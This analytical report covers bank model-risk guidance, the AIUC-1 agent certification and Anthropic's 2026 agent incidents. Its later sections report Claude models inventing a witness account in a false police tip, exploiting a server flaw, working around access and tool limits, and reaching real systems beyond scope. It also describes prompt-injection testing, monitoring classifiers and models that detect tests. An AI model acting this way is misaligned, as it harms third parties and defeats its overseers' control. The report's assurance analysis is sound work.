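A bank also faces less pressure to follow the new guidance. The agencies write that it contains no enforceable standards, so "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk, according to a footnote. Pleune and Kong (2026), of the consulting firm Protiviti, make the same distinction. If a bank never validated its fraud score, an examiner can no longer criticise it for departing from the guidance, and would have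 to show that the omission was unsafe or unsound or led the bank to break a law.

SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* notes that the agencies are more flexible about where validators sit in the organisation. The quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review, not on the structure of the department that does it. A bank with an urgent need may also use a model before validating it, provided it takes more care over the model's limitations.

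In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain covered. For tools outside the guidance, the bank's own risk management and governance practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls".

The guidance therefore covers only part of the dispute agent's work. If the agent consults a fraud score before deciding, the score is a model and the bank would normally validate it. The $500 limit is ordinary rule-based software, so it falls outside the guidance. The agent's decision to deny the claim also falls outside, although it is the hardest step to predict and the one that affects the customer most. The guidance does not define "generative" or "agentic", so a bank could also have trouble classifying a language model that it uses only to produce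 a fraud probability.

Parts of SR 26-2 would suit an AI agent fairly well. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, validators may instead compare the model with others. The agencies also recommend outcomes analysis to test the expert judgment in models that rely heavily on it. A bank is free to apply these ideas to its dispute agent.

### The request for information

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. A request for information is a list of questions for the public, which agencies often publish before they decide whether to write new guidance.

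In July 2026, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described the request as planned, and the agencies do not seem to have issued it by early December. It would be useful for the agencies to ask banks for measured error rates and how those rates changed when a vendor updated its model. Banks usually keep their validation reports confidential, so outsiders have little evidence of how well validation of agents works in practice.

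### Room to adapt or a gap in supervision

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours guidance that can change with the technology. In a speech reported in ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026), she said that banks already use their existing risk-management frameworks for AI and that regulators should help them adopt it safely. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, said it appreciated the planned request for information, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). PYMNTS reported that the Bank Policy Institute, another industry group, has complained that examiners sometimes apply outdated expectations to AI, which makes banks reluctant to use it.

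Chris Stanley gives the most detailed argument for flexibility in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. He argues that a bank can validate a credit model before using it because the model applies a documented method to defined inputs. Validating a generative system before deployment is "nearly impossible", in his view, because its vendor keeps updating it and its users keep finding new uses for it. He adds that not using AI also carries risk. If attackers have AI that finds software flaws, a bank that waits for its validators to approve a defensive tool may be less safe than one that deploys it without waiting. He does not think the exclusion excuses banks from managing generative AI's risks.

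The American Banker essay on unanswered questions agrees that SR 11-7 fitted language models poorly but objects to the exclusion because the agencies provided no replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, and the bank has no guidance on what a good answer would be. The essay also discusses agents that work in a chain. One agent might summarise the shop's evidence, a second decide the dispute and a third write to the customer. If the summary omits a delivery receipt, the second agent may decide correctly on the facts it has and still reach the wrong result. Validating each agent separately could miss this. SR 26-2 includes interactions among models as a source of risk, but banks need not apply that passage to agents because of the exclusion.

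*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state attorneys general had also urged Congress to increase supervision, while federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

Both camps agree that SR 11-7 needed to change, but they differ mainly over whether banks will test enough without a supervisor telling them to. Stanley is right that a validator cannot certify the dispute agent just once, but "nearly impossible" overstates the difficulty. Testing the agent on 400 past disputes before launch could easily expose a bad one, though a good result would not guarantee how the next version behaves.

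Banks lose money on wrongful credits, so they have a strong reason to check for them. They have much less reason to look for wrongful denials, where the customer bears the loss. An internal validator who wanted to delay a launch over wrongful denials could once warn that examiners would object. That warning is less persuasive now, so the gap probably matters most for errors that cost the bank nothing.

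### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC has since addressed agents separately. On November 4, 2026, it published a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name comes from an October executive order. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term includes ordinary customer-service chatbots. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers the others (OCC, 2026).

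Examiners may scale their work to the possible consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. On this approach, the dispute agent deserves more attention than a more advanced system that summarises meetings.

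The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises most of them. For the dispute agent, a bank might:

- write down which disputes the agent may settle, which data it may read and when a person must step in;
- decide whether an analyst approves each decision in advance or monitors the agent with the power to stop it;
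- set thresholds for the agent's performance, covering rare but harmful errors as well as the average;
- test how it would suspend the agent and settle disputes without it;
- repeat its risk assessment after a material change.

The OCC also suggests that some principles of model risk management may be useful for these systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to allow for outputs that vary between runs and models that a vendor updates continuously, which are two of the cases where SR 11-7 did not work. The OCC lets each bank decide how to adapt, and the passage includes no error rate or minimum number of tests.

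None of this is compulsory either. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which creates no new supervisory expectations. A sensible bank will probably read it anyway, since it shows what an examiner may ask. If the bank admits that it has never measured how often its agent wrongly denies a claim, the examiner can pursue the issue but cannot cite the framework as a standard the bank failed to meet.

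### What a bank may still have to show

Examiners do have other grounds for asking. Federal rules generally give a bank ten business days to investigate a disputed debit-card payment, or longer if it credits the customer in the meantime. The same duty applies whether a clerk, a fraud score or an agent handles the dispute. An examiner could sample denied claims and check whether the bank met the deadline and whether the file supports each denial. This would test the agent's decisions, but only those in the sample. If the agent had denied claims without any investigation, the bank would have broken the law regardless of SR 26-2.

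In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. By October they were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

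It is less certain what examiners can do about unsatisfactory answers. Federal regulators have recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to drop those policies because of AI-related risks. An examiner who must show that a practice is unsafe needs evidence of likely harm, and a bank that doesn't measure its agent's errors won't have that evidence to provide.

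State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, often alongside a federal agency. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use. A community bank could therefore face more specific questions about its dispute agent from its state examiner than it would find in SR 26-2.

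Internal auditors can go further, because they test a bank against its own policies. Under SR 26-2, they would normally judge whether the validators' work was rigorous and whether staff followed the policy, rather than repeat the validation. If the bank's policy brings agents into its model programme, auditors can take a list of the model versions that ran during the year and ask for the test results and approval for each. They could also test for effective challenge reasonably well by picking ten of the validator's findings and checking whether anything changed as a result. If the bank has no such policy, auditors can report its absence but have little else to test.

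Sultan Meghji, who writes about bank technology, recommends extending the existing model programme to the riskiest AI systems. Where the programme doesn't fit, because outputs vary or a vendor keeps changing the model, Meghji suggests recording the gap and the compensating control. For the dispute agent, a bank might record that it cannot examine the language model's design and that an analyst therefore reviews every denial above $200. An examiner or auditor can check that the reviews took place, but the bank still cannot examine the model's design.

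The agencies' June 2023 joint guidance on third-party relationships also still applies, and the OCC still linked to it from its website in November 2026. Under it, a bank investigates a vendor before signing, negotiates suitable contract terms, monitors the vendor afterwards and plans for the end of the relationship. For the dispute agent, the bank would want notice before the developer changes the model, the right to stay on an old version while it tests the new one, and prompt reports of incidents. The developer's SOC 2 report can help answer questions about security, but the bank itself has to test the quality of the agent's decisions.

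A large AI developer may refuse to negotiate some of these terms, and a small bank has little power to insist, though it can still decide not to use the model for disputes. Bowman has said the agencies are also updating and simplifying the third-party guidance, so the 2023 version may not last. Tyche Consulting, which sells advice to banks, expects examiners to use their own judgment where uncertainty remains, so they could treat two banks with similar agents quite differently.

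### Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Regulators elsewhere have been more willing to keep AI within their model guidance or to write new guidance for it. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. OSFI's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods and covers anything that processes input data to generate results, so a dispute agent readily fits it.

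The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in a November 2025 consultation. The proposed guidelines cover generative AI and agents by name. They would require financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls throughout the system's life. Institutions would have a 12-month transition period after MAS issues the final version.

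Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied its model-risk principles to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital. The principles define a model almost as SR 11-7 does, but allow its output to be qualitative as well as quantitative. An agent's decision to deny a claim could therefore count as a model output, and the bank would have to explain how it validated the agent.

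## AIUC-1: certification by testing what an agent does

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up. It requires hostile testing for certification, whereas a company can satisfy SOC 2, PCI DSS and HIPAA without anyone sending its agent a hostile message. A vendor submits a particular agent, outsiders examine its controls and try to make it misbehave, and AIUC decides whether to issue a certificate.

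AIUC-1 comes closer than the other regimes to supporting the billing company's hardest claim, that its agent will behave properly however a patient words the request. How much closer depends on what the testers try and what counts as passing, and little of that is public.

### What the standard contains

AIUC reproduced the July 15, 2026 release of the standard in a filing to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* contains 51 active requirements in six domains:

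| Domain | One of its requirements | What it could mean for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Prevent cross-customer data exposure (A005) | Software keeps each clinic's patients separate |
| Security | Prevent unauthorised agent actions (B006) | The agent's account cannot reach the payroll system |
| Safety | Prevent out-of-scope outputs (C004) | The agent declines to give medical advice |
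| Reliability | Restrict unsafe tool calls (D003) | The refund tool rejects amounts above $200 |
| Accountability | Log AI system activity (E015) | An investigator can reconstruct a disputed refund |
| Society | Prevent catastrophic misuse (F002) | The company keeps the AI developer's test results on biological and other weapons |

Some requirements are mandatory and others optional. The optional ones include C007, an alert that sends high-risk outputs to a human reviewer, and C009, a way for users to pause or stop the system. Within each requirement, AIUC separates controls a company should have from those it may add. Under D003, the company should check tool calls, cap transactions and log them, and it may add human approval of sensitive actions. A clinic can't assume that a person approves large refunds just because the agent has a certificate.

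AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In early 2026, for example, it merged the requirement to document system changes into the one on accountability for them. Frequent revision is sensible when attacks change quickly, but two certificates issued a year apart may cover different requirements. A clinic should therefore ask which release of the standard a certificate was based on.

AIUC-accredited auditors assess the controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews the auditor's materials and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says the process starts with choosing which agents to assess, usually those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. It then typically takes four to eight weeks. The audit is annual and the technical tests are quarterly.

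### Evidence for the refund tool

In its filing, AIUC uses an unauthorised refund to illustrate how the evidence fits together. For the billing agent, the company would need:

- the configuration that lists which tools the agent may call and how software checks each call (D003.1);
- the limits on the size or rate of refunds (D003.2);
- the records of the agent's tool calls (D003.3);
- a report from an outside tester who tried to get unauthorised actions, restricted data or decisions outside the agent's scope (D004.1).

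The first three would be familiar to an accountant who does SOC 2 audits. Sensiba, an accounting firm that assesses companies against AIUC-1, says it reviews production code, configuration and logs. AIUC lets the company choose the size of its limits. A limit of $200 per refund would satisfy the wording of the requirement, but the agent could still split a larger refund into several smaller ones. Only a cap on each patient's total refunds, such as $200 a week, would prevent that.

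The tester's report is the new kind of evidence in AIUC-1. A tester might sign in as a patient and demand $600 in three instalments, paste in a forged message from the clinic's manager, or upload a letter with an instruction hidden in white text. In the April 2026 copy of the standard on myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, D004 was mandatory and required tests at least every three months.

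Fieldguide, a certified company, reports in *What AIUC-1 Certification Means for AI in Audit* that the testers attack the deployed system instead of reading a policy about it. The tests therefore cover the billing company's own tools and instructions as well as the model. AIUC argues in its filing that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a configured agent is under proper control.

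B006, on unauthorised actions, calls for prevention and detection. As evidence of prevention, the company can show the list of services the agent may contact and the network rules that block the rest. As evidence of detection, it can show an alert that fires when the agent tries to contact any other service, and the log of past attempts. An auditor can test both controls by trying to open the payroll system with the agent's credential.

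A separate requirement, B001, calls for testing the agent at least quarterly with attacks that include prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls. If a tester gets the agent to try to access the payroll system and the network blocks the attempt, the enforced limit worked but the model failed. A good report would record both results, because the network would no longer stop the attack if an engineer opened that connection for another reason.

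### Refunds within the limit

A $150 refund to a patient who isn't owed one uses an approved tool and stays under the cap. C012 fits this case better than D004, under which a tester might count the refund as a decision outside the agent's scope. C012 requires outside testers to test, at least every three months, for the high-risk outputs on the company's own list of risks. If that list includes "a refund the clinic does not owe", an independent tester has to try to get the agent to issue one.

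The company writes that list itself under C001, so it has the same temptation as a vendor that chooses its own SOC 2 promises. But under C001, the list should reflect what the system can do and where the company uses it, so an auditor could reasonably object if the list for a refund agent omitted refunds given wrongly. An auditor who knows little about billing may be less likely to notice that the list also omits refunds wrongly refused.

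Even a thorough attack test would not measure how often the agent errs with ordinary patients. If 200 dishonest stories fail to win a refund, the company has good evidence that the agent resists those stories and similar ones, but it still doesn't know whether the agent misreads 1 percent or 6 percent of honest requests. The company would need something like the bank validator's comparison with experienced analysts to find out, and AIUC-1 does not specifically require one.

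### When the model changes

Under E004, the company must define which changes need approval and name a person accountable for each. AIUC's examples include switching models, materially changing the agent's main instructions, adding or removing safeguards, and making any change that shifts performance on the company's own evaluations by 10 percent in either direction. C002 calls for internal tests before the company deploys such a change.

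Outside testing happens quarterly, not whenever the agent's model changes. If the billing company switches models the day after a test, the agent could run for almost three months on a version that no outsider has attacked. The requirements and controls contain no rule that suspends the certificate in the meantime. In the same filing, AIUC recommends that banks do a targeted reassessment when a model version changes. AIUC could reasonably apply that standard to its own certificates.

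The 10 percent example would help most when the AI developer replaces a model without telling anyone, if the company reruns its evaluations often enough to notice. It would miss a change in rare failures. If improper disclosures rose from one conversation in 10,000 to one in 500, an overall score would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### What is public about one certified agent

KPMG (2026) announced in August that aIQ Capture, which it describes as an agentic "organizational intelligence platform", had become the first AIUC-1 certified product from a Big Four accounting firm. The product went through more than 900 technical tests in areas including hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

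The announcement names the product, but a customer would also want to know which model versions, tools and data the testers covered, and how many tests failed. None of this seems to be public. "No critical or major vulnerabilities" suggests that someone graded the failures by severity and that an agent can pass with minor ones. Grading by severity is sensible, but a tester might treat the disclosure of a single patient's balance as minor when the patient's clinic might consider it more serious.

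AIUC sets no pass mark in the standard's requirements and controls. Read literally, D004 requires a company to appoint qualified testers, have them test every quarter, and document the results and repairs, without setting a maximum failure rate. AIUC presumably applies some threshold when deciding whether to issue a certificate, but an outsider can't tell whether two companies had to meet the same one.

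The number of tests is also hard to interpret. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by the security vendor Mindgard, puts the standard's adversarial scenarios at more than 5,000, over five times KPMG's figure. The larger number may describe the whole library, from which AIUC picks the scenarios that suit each agent, or the two companies may count differently. Testers choose their attacks instead of sampling real conversations, so neither number directly gives a failure rate for patients.

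Some of the missing detail probably exists but is not public. Fin, whose customer-service agent is certified, writes in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that a company that passes receives an audit report with the evaluation results, along with the certificate and a badge. A clinic should ask the billing company for that report. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

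The report would still describe the agent as the vendor set it up for testing. If the billing company serves 200 clinics with different refund rules, AIUC is unlikely to have tested all 200 versions. AIUC acknowledges in its filing to regulators that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has properly configured and controlled a particular use.

### The combination with SOC 2

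On October 19, 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering for AI agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments. Bramwell reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

The SOC 2 half ends in an accountant's opinion, while the AIUC-1 half ends in a certificate from AIUC. If the opinion names only the SOC 2 criteria, the accountant has not vouched for the attack tests, even if the clinic receives both documents together. One firm could work on both halves, since Schellman and Sensiba each offer SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 audits, and that would make the distinction easier for a clinic to miss.

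Comparing the two reports could provide evidence that neither provides alone. A Type 2 report may include the accountant's tests of model-change tickets, and the AIUC-1 report should identify which model versions the testers attacked. If the tickets show four versions during the year and the test reports cover three of them, the clinic knows that patients dealt with a version that had no outside test for part of the year.

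The scopes of the SOC 2 report and the certificate also have to match. The report may describe the whole billing service, while the certificate covers one agent. If the company later adds an agent that negotiates payment plans, the report could cover the new agent while the certificate does not. The draft SOC 2 criteria would narrow the gap between the report and the certificate only a little, because they mention prompt manipulation only in points of focus.

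### AIUC's several roles

Most of the criticism concerns AIUC's multiple roles rather than the content of the standard. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

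According to Schellman, AIUC's own team also looks for gaps in the company's controls before the audit and works with the company to close them. This may well make the agent safer, but a tester who suggested a filter for hidden instructions has some interest in finding that it works. PCI SSC avoids this conflict by not letting assessors test customised controls they helped design.

The vendor also influences certification by choosing its auditor. According to Zeltser, the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agents to certify. (AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July.) A company with a cautious agent that answers questions and a riskier one that pays refunds could certify only the first and put the badge on its home page.

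Vendors choose and pay their assessors under both SOC 2 and AIUC-1, but oversight of the assessors differs. The AICPA writes the SOC 2 criteria but leaves the examinations to accountants, who undergo peer review. No outside body accredits AIUC.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. The argument is good in principle, because an insurer that misses a weakness has to pay the claim, while an accountant who misses one may suffer some embarrassment years later. Unlike a certifier, an insurer also needs accurate test results to set its prices.

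How well the argument works depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard reports that AIUC earns a commission on policies that a partner insurer carries. If so, the partner bears most of the cost of a bad certificate. AIUC would still have a reason to test carefully, because it could lose the partnership after a run of claims, but this incentive is weaker and slower to take effect than its founders suggest. It also doesn't extend to certified agents whose owners never bought a policy, since their failures lead to no claims.

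Insurance also directs attention to losses that someone can claim for. A breach of 5,000 patient accounts would be expensive, so an insurer will want to know how the agent handles prompt injection. If a patient gives up on a $90 refund the clinic owed her, her loss will probably never lead to a claim. Insurers, like the bank with its card disputes, have little financial reason to look for that kind of error.

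The record is too short to settle any of this. AgentCertified, a site about agent certification, dates the first policy backed by AIUC-1 to February 2026 and names ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, as the policyholder. Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that it was the first certified platform for audit and advisory work. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported in November that BlackLine was the first certified in financial operations software. Such firsts are to be expected when a standard is about a year old. Comparing losses on certified agents with losses on similar uncertified agents will take several years of claims, and longer if AIUC and its partner don't publish the figures.

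AIUC is fairly open about some of these problems. It tells the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". Publishing its pass marks and the share of agents that fail would do more to answer its critics. AIUC could reasonably keep the attack scripts secret, since vendors might otherwise train their agents to pass.

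The standard itself also has a weakness. The main evidence for the two requirements in its society domain is the AI developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the billing company can submit documents that the developer wrote. That is probably enough for a refund agent, but a buyer who sees "society" among the six domains might think AIUC had tested for these dangers itself.

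### Agreed-upon procedures

A clinic that distrusts hidden pass marks could instead ask for an agreed-upon-procedures report, in which an accountant carries out specific steps the client has agreed to and reports the findings without giving an opinion. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* advertises such reports for AI systems, covering areas such as access controls, monitoring and model changes. It lists companies that use AI in billing among the likely customers.

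The billing company and a group of clinics might agree on these procedures:

1. Obtain the payment processor's complete list of refunds for September and select 300 at random.
2. Compare each refund with the patient's account and the clinic's written refund rules.
3. List every refund that the rules did not allow.
4. Send the agent 50 scripted requests for improper refunds and record each reply, with the date and model version.

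The report might then state that four of the 300 refunds broke the rules and that the agent paid two of the 50 scripted requests. It would not say whether these results were acceptable. A clinic whose previous biller was careless might accept four in 300, while another clinic might cancel the contract.

I expect many buyers to find these numbers more useful than a clean certificate for judging a behavioural claim, because they can apply their own threshold.

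However, the steps must be precise enough for two accountants to get the same answer, so they cannot include checking refunds against a rule that depends on a manager's discretion.

The main weakness is that the accountant doesn't judge whether the procedures were the right ones. A billing company that chose the procedures by itself could leave out the scripted requests or select refunds from a quiet month, and the report would contain no objection. Clinics should therefore help write the procedures and have the accountant repeat them after the model changes.

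### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 has outside oversight that AIUC-1 lacks. It is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to manage its use of AI. Certification bodies audit companies against the standard, and separate accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, which received its own in May 2025.

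It provides much less evidence about any one agent. An auditor might confirm that the billing company assesses the risks of its agent, measures refund errors every month, and investigates when they exceed the company's limit. If the limit is 1 percent at one company and 5 percent at another, both could hold the same certificate. A clinic could not tell from either certificate whether a patient could persuade the agent to open someone else's account.

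A management system matters between tests. If AIUC's testers find in March that the agent obeys instructions hidden in uploaded letters, the company has to assign the repair, check it, and account for the problem when it changes models in May. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can look for evidence that the company routinely does this. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both certificates for a similar reason. KPMG has both. It obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2025, nine months before AIUC certified aIQ Capture.

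## Anthropic's 2026 agent incidents and the limits of control testing

In July 2026, an AI agent that Anthropic was running in one of its own tests sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed the tip and several other incidents on October 9. Few companies publish this much about their agents' mistakes, so the incidents offer a rough check on what an auditor's usual tests would have caught.

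### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got round limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

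The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It had been assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report. On July 18 it reached a police site for tips about open murder cases. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, and submitted the form. The site gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

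Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

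Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, because nothing had blocked Claude's task. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches these actions.

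Outsiders can't calculate how often these incidents happen. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Anthropic had already disclosed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. All four exercises came from the same evaluation partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

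The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case in August. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11 and 35 percent. AISI ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

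### What control tests would have found

An access review compares what an agent can reach with what someone has authorised. In the police tip incident, the two matched because Anthropic had deliberately given Claude internet access. A careful reviewer might still have asked why an agent that invents its own tasks could submit forms on strangers' websites. But that is an objection to the design, and it would have persuaded Anthropic only if someone there had thought a harmful submission was likely.

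An access review would have been far more useful for the four incidents with the misconfigured network. An assessor with no knowledge of language models could have tried to open an outside website from inside each test environment. A successful connection would have exposed the fault before any model ran. The check has to cover every environment, since a correct configuration in one does not show that the others are correct.

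The logs contained the false tip, so a reviewer who read the right transcript could have found it much earlier. An ordinary audit sample would almost certainly have missed such a rare event. Anthropic found the first three cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. If each incident was in a single transcript, a random sample of 25 would have had about a 1 in 1,900 chance of including at least one of them.

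Anthropic's scan also covered an incomplete population, a problem auditors would recognise. It missed a set of transcripts from sessions with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further incidents of similar severity. An auditor might have caught the gap earlier by comparing the list of transcripts with the network's connection records.

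An incident-response exercise usually begins with a simulated alert and measures how staff handle it. For the police tip, such an exercise would have covered the nine days between discovery and notification, but not the 72 days before discovery, when nobody had an alert to respond to. A better exercise would plant an event, such as an improper submission to a form the company itself controls, without telling staff, and measure how long they take to notice it.

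At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The police tip involved neither, so this classifier might well not have blocked it. Rijo reports that Anthropic's newer tooling blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and future cases may differ.

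None of these tests would have predicted that Claude would invent a witness account. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data or making any "destructive" submission, but "did not rule out form submissions" in general. Most people would know not to send a false tip even if no rule prohibited it, but an auditor who compared the log with these instructions might not have recorded a deviation, because it is arguable whether a false tip is "destructive".

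### Anthropic's own audits

Anthropic had been audited before the 2026 incidents. It announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system in January 2025. It also offers customers a SOC 2 Type 2 report and holds a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for information security.

The SOC 2 report probably did not cover the test that produced the tip. SOC 2 reports describe a service that customers buy, and in this test Anthropic was running its own model on other people's websites. Only the report's system description could show whether the test was covered, and it is not public. The management-system certificate is more relevant because its standard covers how a company develops and tests AI. But an auditor would mainly check that Anthropic had a process for assessing the risks of its tests and followed it, so a company could pass without having considered police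 tip forms among those risks.

These audits may all have been accurate about what they examined. But none was designed to test whether Claude would behave sensibly on a stranger's website, so a customer who took them as evidence that it would was misreading them.

### How much a run of clean tests proves

An assessor could instead test the behaviour directly, by giving the agent many tasks and counting failures. Suppose the agent fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

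p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3 divided by n. If the agent then takes a million actions a year, the bound allows for the following number of failures:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 113,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row uses a common audit sample size, and 5,000 is roughly the number of adversarial scenarios in AIUC-1's library, by Mindgard's count. The actual number of failures may be much lower than the bound, or zero.

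The same formula applies to a monitor. Anthropic's wider scan found all four of the incidents it already knew about. That result alone is consistent with a scan that misses as many as 53 percent of such incidents.

Even these bounds are optimistic unless several conditions hold, one of which is that the trials are independent. If a tester writes 50 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, the total is 5,000 trials, but the versions of a scenario may all pass or fail together. If they always do, the tester has only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is 5.8 percent instead of 0.06 percent.

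The test cases must also resemble real use, and ideally the tester draws them at random from it. Clinics' patients will send the billing agent requests that no tester thought of, and some will be harder than the test cases. Anthropic's tests on random web pages had an advantage here, because a tester probably wouldn't have thought to write a scenario in which an agent might pose as a murder witness.

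If the model, its instructions or its tools change, the count of trials must start again. Results from the old version are still some guide to the new one, but the formula no longer gives a bound on the failure rate. The grader must also recognise every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound for 5,000 apparently clean trials doubles to 0.12 percent.

### Models that recognise a test

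The formula also assumes that the agent acts the same way in tests as in use. People often act differently when watched, and an auditor who observes a clinic's billing manager approving a refund knows that the manager may be more careful than usual. A language model might also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

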